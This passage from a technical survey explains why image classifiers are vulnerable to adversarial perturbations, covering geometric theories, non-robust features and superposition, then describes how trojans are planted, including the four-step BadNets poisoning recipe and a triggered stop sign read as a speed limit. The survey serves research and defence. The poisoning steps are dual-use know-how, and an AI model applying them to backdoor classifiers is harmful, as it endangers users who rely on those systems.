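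Higher resolution also made attacks easier in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments on 192 networks. For a seed classifier built on CLIP, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The total ℓ2 length of the change roughly doubled, while that of the image grew about sixfold. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. The theorems predict this trend but don't apply to the data, so the researchers leave open whether the images or the design of the networks causes it.

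### Too few training pictures

Learning a robust classifier may take more data than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for a simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each input has d values and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Value i equals yθᵢ plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the learner must estimate the list θ from examples.

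Suppose d is 3,072, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4.5. The learner takes one example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is very inaccurate, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier sums its 3,072 terms, so it labels about 99.6% of new inputs correctly.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Errors in the weights do not cancel in that sum, and accuracy falls to about 1% when the weights come from a single example. Averaging ten examples makes the weights accurate enough for about 98% robust accuracy. With the exact θ, robust accuracy would be above 99.99%, so the failure with one example comes from too little data.

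In Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, the noise increases in proportion to the fourth root of d, the number of input dimensions. One training example is enough for high clean accuracy, however large d is. For a fixed attack budget, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d, apart from a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm. The value of √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224 by 224 photograph. These numbers are not predictions for real networks, because photographs do not follow a bell curve around a single average picture.

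Schmidt and colleagues also found a gap between ordinary and robust learning on popular image datasets. The gains from synthetic pictures in adversarial training fit their argument. Not all the extra pictures need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part does not depend on the correct label, so a network can learn it from unlabelled pictures. Training this way improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

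More data may not close the performance gap between robust and ordinary models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that extra data can widen it. Bartoldson and colleagues predict a limit on robust accuracy, which also suggests that more data may not be enough, although part of that limit is due to altered pictures that fool people.

### Hard to find, or too small to be smooth

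Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier could take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task on which a simple linear classifier is accurate and a robust classifier exists. A few examples contain enough information to identify the robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Statistical-query algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as many standard training methods do.

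*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats this as an obstacle separate from lack of data. However, the proof concerns a task built to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a law that relates smoothness to the size of a network. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a model with p weights fits n examples with partly random labels, and the inputs have d dimensions and satisfy a concentration condition, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

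√(nd/p)

About n weights are enough to fit n training pictures of d values each, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If the pictures vary in only about 20 dimensions, the figure is about one million.

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million weights. Under the law, that is either too few for a fully smooth fit or more than enough, depending on which dimension is right. In practice, the network has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The law gives only a minimum size for a smooth network, so a network that is large enough may still be steep if training doesn't reward smoothness.

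### The dimpled manifold

Several researchers have suggested that networks' decision boundaries lie close to real images because this makes training easier. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) give the most detailed version in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They treat natural images as lying on a thin sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, with different classes in different places on it. In their model the decision boundary stays close to the sheet, though one might expect it to cut through like a wall between, say, cats and dogs.

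They propose that the boundary instead lies almost flat against the sheet. Early in training, it moves close to the whole sheet, which they call clinging. It then develops shallow dimples that pass below the cat pictures and above the dog pictures. Gentle bends are enough to separate the classes because the network's output changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the sheet. An attacker therefore needs only a small step off the sheet, and the perturbation looks like noise because it does not point towards pictures of the other class. In this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to turn more sharply, which reduces accuracy.

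Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two and three dimensions. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. But that distance was already small before training, so clinging cannot fully explain why it is small.

They also approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. Most of each perturbation was perpendicular to the sheet. This is weak evidence, because the sheet has only a tenth to a hundredth as many dimensions as the full space, so even a random change would be mostly perpendicular. A better test restricted PGD to changes either along the sheet or off it. Changes along the sheet had to be much larger to fool the classifier, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they looked meaningful, such as reshaping a plane's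 wings to make it resemble a bird. Changes off the sheet were nearly as small as unrestricted ones.

However, the autoencoder discards fine detail, some of which may help to identify the object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to real but fragile patterns of this kind, and Shamir and colleagues consider this account compatible with their own. Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold, as Gilmer and colleagues' attack on the sphere showed.

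### Class regions that fill image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the region of image space that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that each region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of one class vary in only 10 to 20. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every dimension, every picture of a dog should be close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy, and their regions tended to lie farther from other pictures.

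The measured dimension may be high partly because of how the regions are sampled. Each sample starts as random noise and is changed along the gradient until the network classifies it with high confidence. If that takes only a small change, the samples are still mostly the original noise, which varies in every dimension. A high measured dimension would then be another sign of the network's vulnerability to small changes, and the cause of that vulnerability would still be unknown.

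The simplified model also gives distances larger than the actual ones. It treats the region as an ellipsoid, and the calculated average squared distance to it falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change possible under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

Some networks are vulnerable before any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows this for convolutional networks, extending earlier proofs for other networks with random weights. A linear classifier gives a rough idea of why. With random weights, the typical distance from a picture to its boundary is the picture's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that is 1.8% of the length. The changes DeepFool made to pictures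 to fool a trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 2.3%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that training has to push boundaries away from pictures and may not push them far.

### Unavoidable, likely or still unexplained

Concentration of measure, lack of data and limited computation can each make vulnerability unavoidable, but only under conditions that nobody has shown to hold for photographs. The measured volumes are strong evidence that the conditions of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem do not hold for photographs. The explanations based on linearity, tilting and dimples describe what training tends to produce. These effects could make vulnerability likely, but a better training method might avoid it.

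Human vision is also evidence against the broadest claims. A theorem about every classifier applies to people too, so if photographs met its conditions, people would be fooled by changes as small as those that fool networks. The difference between people and networks is easier to explain if adversarial examples come from the way networks learn.

Transfer is the hardest finding to explain. Concentration implies that most pictures are near an error, but not that two networks' errors are in the same places. The proofs for random networks have the same limitation. In the numerical version of Schmidt and colleagues' task, with two classifiers each trained on a different single example, the attack that cuts the first classifier's accuracy to 1% leaves the second's at about 99%.

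The linear account explains transfer by models having similar weights, which fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' finding that gradients were nearly perpendicular between models. Tilting could produce transfer if networks tilted the same way. But tilts caused by overfitting should differ between training sets, and perturbations transferred even between MNIST networks that shared no training pictures. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

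## Explanations from the features that models learn

Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a small change to the image. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain transfer, which the geometric accounts do not explain. Two networks that share no training pictures can still learn the same patterns, because pictures of cats resemble each other. A perturbation that reverses these patterns for one network should therefore also fool other networks that rely on them.

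### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, they distinguish features as follows.

- A useful feature tends to have the same sign as the label, so the average of y·f(x) is above zero.
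- A robust feature stays useful under attack. The average of y·f(x + δ) remains above zero even when the attacker picks the worst δ within the budget for each picture.
- A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can push that average below zero.

The earlier artificial task, with 900 weak features and one strong one, has both kinds of feature. The attack described there lowers the usefulness of the weak features' rescaled average from about 0.95 to −0.95, but lowers the strong feature's usefulness only from 0.90 to 0.70.

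Ordinary training does not account for this difference. It favours any feature that predicts the label, which can include a trojan's trigger if someone has planted one in the training data.

### Training without the non-robust features

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to choose them. They treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features and used them to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training set.

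1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
2. For each training picture, start from another training picture chosen at random.
3. Change the pixels of that second picture until the robust network's features for it match those of the first.
4. Give the result the first picture's label.

Any feature the robust network ignores still comes mostly from the random starting picture, so it does not help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the original test pictures.

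| Training pictures | Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network, given the right pictures. This is evidence against attributing vulnerability to the training method or the network's design alone. However, the rebuilt pictures carry information from an adversarially trained network, so the new network indirectly gained some of the benefit of that training. It was also much less robust than the original.

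### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment reversed the first by making the non-robust features the only ones that pointed to the assigned label. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target label for each training picture and used PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to alter the picture so that an ordinary network output that label. They then relabeled the picture with the target. A picture that still looks like a cat to a person might now be labeled "ship".

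The researchers made two such sets. In the random-label set, each picture's target class was chosen at random. In the shifted-label set, every class took the label of the next class on the list, so all the cats were labelled "deer" and all the dogs "frog". New networks were trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, then tested on the normal test set, which has unaltered pictures and correct labels. The researchers repeated this on a reduced version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

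| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random-label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Shifted-label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A person who learned from the shifted-label set would score even lower, because they would learn, for example, to label cats as deer. The networks were trained only on pictures whose labels looked wrong, yet they classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

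The perturbation towards "deer" must have contained something that real pictures of deer also contain. Otherwise, the new network would have learned to associate "deer" with a quirk that ordinary pictures of deer don't have, which would not have helped on the test. The result was surprising because many researchers had thought that adversarial perturbations exploited meaningless quirks of a network.

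A further check by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. When they made the shifted-label set with an adversarially trained network, the new network trained on it scored 5.8% on the correct test labels and 65.5% on test labels shifted in the same way, so it had learned from the visible animals. When they used an ordinary network instead, the scores were 43.7% and 16.2%, so the new network had relied more on the faint patterns, even though the visible animals also predicted its training labels.

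The experiment also offers evidence about why adversarial examples transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted-label dataset made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that scored higher on the normal test set. This is what one would expect if transfer comes from shared features, though five designs is a small sample.

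### Leaked cues and borrowed knowledge

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, together with the authors' answers. Two of the replies offer other reasons why a network might learn from wrong labels.

One possible reason is that the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature doesn't predict them before the attack. But the attack pushes each picture slightly towards its new label, so the feature now averages 0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in those labelled "dog". A network can learn the correct rule from that small difference. Shifted labels rule out this explanation, because a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9 after the attack, so a network using the feature would learn the wrong rule.

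Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak with ten provably robust features. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the random-label set, but 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set. The shifted-label result is therefore the stronger evidence for non-robust features. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 score was 63.3%, so the leak may matter more than this comparison suggests. A nonlinear classifier might also find more of it.

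In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh shows that a feature could meet the definition of useful and non-robust merely by adding a robust, useful pattern to a fragile, useless one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but point out that such features could not explain the shifted-label result. The attack would reverse only the useless part, so a model would still learn the wrong label from the useful part.

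*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training pictures. A new network trained only on the 18,768 pictures that the first network mislabelled reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

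Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns to classify as another does by copying its outputs. Even a network's errors reveal how it classifies. In a more extreme case, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on those pictures and labels then recognised 91.04% of real digits.

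Engstrom and colleagues reply that the copied knowledge consists of features. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass as a frog, it may have associated green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn that useful association from the mistake. This seems right, but it makes the original result less special. The result shows that the attacked network's useful knowledge affects the perturbations, and it would be hard to infer much more from the test score alone.

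### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples without useful features. An ordinary targeted attack lowers one network's loss for the target label. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the correct label, which discourages changes that would mean something to them. In symbols, it minimises

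J(f, x′, y\*) + the average over i of J(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. All were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights.

The attack still fooled its target almost every time, but the adversarial examples it produced rarely transferred, even to a newly trained network outside the ten. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. The table gives all results in per cent. The last two columns show how often a new network gave test pictures the correct label and how often it gave them the next label on the list.

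| Attack | Fools its target | Transfers | Correct label learned | Shifted label learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned from the visible objects but learned nothing helpful from the perturbations. Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs", or quirks of one network, and the attack method affects whether an attacker finds this kind or another.

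A second demonstration used all-black and all-white pictures, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9, because black and white are so far apart. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost any test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to memorise the noise in those pictures, which made its output change sharply in response to small changes in the input. After one epoch, before it had memorised the wrong labels, it was still robust.

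Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not be enough, because a network without bugs could still rely on non-robust features. They say they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, although their title could easily suggest it. They also argue that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link to transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. Distillation alone cannot explain why the new network learned nothing from them, because Nakkiran's labels also matched the attacked network's outputs.

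One of their arguments is weaker than they suggest. They say that if PGD's perturbations contained only a small leak of useful features, a new network would rely mainly on the visible objects. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ test with ordinary PGD, the new network did rely more on the visible objects, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The balance between faint and visible patterns therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

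*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, says that the sceptics could not refute the result and ended up extending it. That is fair for the claim that useful non-robust features exist, but Nakkiran refuted the broader idea that every adversarial example depends on them.

### Texture and shape

None of this shows what the useful but fragile patterns look like. Engstrom and colleagues mention another *Distill* reply, which found that networks can learn to classify pictures from their finest detail alone, even when that detail looks meaningless to people. Texture is a more familiar example of a cue that networks and people use differently.

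In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos et al. (2018) tested whether classifiers rely more on shape or texture, using pictures in which the two disagreed. For one picture, they used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%.

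In tests on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, researchers counted only answers that matched one or the other. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted with the textures of random paintings so that texture no longer predicted the label. After this training, it chose the shape 81% of the time.

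This is strong evidence that a network can be accurate while relying on different cues than people do, and that changing the data can change which cues it learns. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because covering a cat in elephant skin is an easily visible change, far larger than 8/255. The robustness gain mentioned in the paper's full title is against distortions such as noise, not attacks that use the network's gradients.

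### People can be swayed too

If non-robust features predict what is in a picture, human vision might also respond to them a little. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they can't use fine patterns spread across a whole picture. Under either explanation, these features could still affect people slightly.

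In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fooled several networks at once, with a budget of 32/255, would also affect people. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a patterned mask, and chose between two labels. The perturbations pushed their choices towards the attacker's label. The same perturbations had less effect when turned upside down, so they did not work simply by making the pictures harder to see.

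Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither version looked like a cat, but the researchers had perturbed one to make a network more likely to classify it as a cat. People picked that one more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

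The effect on people was much smaller than on networks. Someone who slightly favours one picture of a vase as "more cat-like" still knows that it shows a vase, but a network may label the same picture "cat" with high confidence. Asking people to choose between two pictures is designed to reveal a very slight bias, so the result is not comparable with an attack success rate. The outright human errors on strongly attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, described earlier, came from perturbations made against a robust network.

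*Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often work out which wrong label a network had given an image, including for handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed. But the changes to the digits were easy to see, and people can recognise what might have confused a machine without being confused themselves.

Together, these experiments make it less likely that all perturbations are meaningless to people. They are consistent with the idea that networks give some useful features much more weight than people do. But they don't show that a person's slight bias and a network's large error come from the same features.

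### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores what it learns. A "feature" here is a direction inside the network that stands for something in the picture, such as fur or a wheel. A layer that outputs d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles. But most features are absent from most pictures, so a network can fit in more than d by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, a ResNet-18 has to compute scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from the 512 numbers in the last layer before its output.

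Overlap causes interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

reading of j = aⱼ + the sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The product vⱼ·vᵢ measures the overlap. It is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

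Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as three arrows 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero, as many networks do, gives 1, 0 and 0, which are the features' true strengths.

Now an attacker adds features 2 and 3, each with strength 0.3. The reading of feature 1 falls to 1 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.7. The other two readings are each 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.15 = −0.35, which the network sets to zero. Its output therefore shows a weaker feature 1 and no trace of the two features that weakened it.

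With more features, the small contributions can add up to a larger error. Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, and 50 of them overlap with feature 1 by 0.16 each. If the attacker gives each of those 50 a strength of only 0.1, the reading of feature 1 rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.8, although feature 1 is absent. Small contributions added up in the same way to change the output of the linear cat-and-dog classifier. In ordinary pictures, few of the 50 would be present together, so errors this large are rare.

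### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and estimates the original 100 from them. An attack changes the input vector by up to 10% of its length to make the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible.

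Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the data. A network stores many more features when each is rarely present, because their overlap then does less damage. The researchers trained 30 networks, varying the chance that each feature was present from 100% down to 10%. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Under the main attack, vulnerability dipped where networks stored features in opposite pairs.

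They then reversed the experiment by training the toy networks adversarially. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network. So in the toy model, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a trained classifier. They used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes, and measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of directions, chosen from a much longer list. Gorton and Lewis expect it to make larger errors when more features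 overlap. Its errors were smaller on the more robust networks, whether it could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time.

In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 of the autoencoder's directions became active for clean pictures, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. This fits the idea that a strong attack works by slightly activating many features.

The weak point is that the autoencoder's errors measure the overlap between features only indirectly. Gorton and Lewis say that they can't think of another reason for the smaller errors, but a plausible one is that adversarial training discards so much information that a layer's output becomes simpler and easier to rebuild, whether or not its features overlap less. They also give the widths of the networks' four stages as 256 to 2,048, but ResNet-18's last stage has a width of 512, so either the figures or the name of the network may be wrong.

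### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues made more exact predictions. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack instead of making the usual assumption that it hasn't changed. The network must compress the evidence for k classes into m numbers.

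The best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k has a simple formula:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ, even if that class has nothing to do with j or k. PGD, which does not use this formula, found nearly the same perturbations. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

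When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes in directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Whether attacks transferred between networks also depended on how the classes overlapped. When the features in the data occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together in the data, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This offers a reason why attacks transfer, which the proofs about high-dimensional geometry do not.

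The evidence from real pictures is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They used only the final weights to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

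These correlations show that overlap shapes the attacks on tightly compressed networks, but not that it makes those networks vulnerable. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool even though their final layers have more than enough dimensions to keep ten classes separate. Overlap in the final layer therefore can't explain much of their vulnerability, though overlap in earlier layers might. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

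### Do the two accounts compete?

The accounts mostly address different questions, since non-robust features are patterns in the data and superposition is a way for a network to store patterns. A network could learn thousands of faint but useful patterns and, because there are so many, store them in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis suggest a similar explanation for the shifted-label result, in which perturbations are interfering mixtures of useful features.

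Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts. He used the same kind of toy network but chose in advance which of the 100 features to call robust. He multiplied those 30 features by 6 and the other 70, which he called non-robust, by 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. He argues that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap.

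The set-up makes this result almost inevitable. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average input length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. At the sparsest level, the budget is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can have, so the attacker can easily swamp the weak features, and the network stops using them. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here only means weak, rather than predictive but reversible by an attack.

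The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the data and on how much the attacker is allowed to change the image. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the label.

Simple examples show that either cause alone can make a classifier vulnerable to attack. In the task with 900 weak features, each feature has its own input to a linear classifier, so the features don't overlap, but an attack still reverses the classifier's answers. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, a wide enough network has no adversarial examples, so the narrow network's vulnerability comes from overlap rather than from the data. Researchers don't yet know how much each cause contributes in a real classifier.

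An experiment could separate the effects of non-robust features and superposition by varying them independently. Researchers could make artificial pictures with known features, some with non-robust features and some without, and train both narrow and wide networks on each kind. The total number of features would have to stay the same. If non-robust features matter most, a wide network should stay vulnerable whenever they are present. If superposition matters most, a wide network should become robust even when non-robust features are present, and a narrow one should stay vulnerable even when they are absent. Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt pictures don't keep the number of features constant, because removing non-robust features also leaves the network with less to store, so their result fits both explanations.

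The same test would be harder on photographs, because changing a network's width changes more than its superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of their CIFAR-10 vision transformer from ten dimensions to two, its clean accuracy also fell from 89.3% to 58.7%.

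## How a trojan is planted

Unlike the weaknesses described so far, a trojan comes from tampering, and two conditions define it. If T is the operation that puts the trigger into a picture and t is the label the attacker wants, then for nearly every picture x with correct label y,

C(x) = y and C(T(x)) = t

The first condition keeps clean accuracy normal, and the second means that the attack success rate is high. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) calculate this rate only on pictures outside the target class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures per class, so for the target "bird" the attacker adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the network labels 8,820 of those "bird", the rate is 98%. Including the real birds would inflate the rate, because even a network without a trojan would score about 10% by labeling them correctly.

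A trojan can do more than make a network output one chosen label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines it more broadly, as a second task that the network performs when the trigger is present. One network in the paper reads two-digit numbers. Given a picture of 73, it normally outputs 73, but one trigger makes it add the digits and output 10, and another makes it multiply them and output 21. The network read numbers correctly 96% of the time without a trigger and did the arithmetic correctly about 95% of the time with one.

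*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker can choose almost any pattern as a trigger, whereas a universal perturbation has to be computed from the model. But the attacker must first find a way to change the model.

### BadNets

The simplest way to plant a trojan is to add bad examples to the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) did this in four steps.

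1. Choose a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a target label.
2. Copy some of the training pictures, picked at random, and stamp the trigger on each copy.
3. Give the copies the target label, whatever they show.
4. Add them to the training set and train the network as usual.

The square is the only feature of a stamped truck picture that predicts the label "bird". The network can lower its loss on all the stamped copies by learning one rule, that the square means "bird", and this rule doesn't raise its loss on pictures without the square.

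Papers usually give the amount of poison as a share of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 1% is 500 pictures. Gu and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that works, because they assumed that the attacker runs the training. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 pictures, or 0.15%, were enough.

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as one of the triggers. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time. Some filters in the network's first layer had come to detect the trigger.

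They then trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note stuck to the sign. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
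|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The networks' average accuracy would pass a validation test, as Gu and colleagues conclude, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on speed-limit signs, which a user who checked each class separately might notice. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A trojaned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only one photograph.

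### Triggers that are harder to see

A yellow square is easy to spot, both in the training data and on the street. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead blended a faint pattern k into the whole picture:

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

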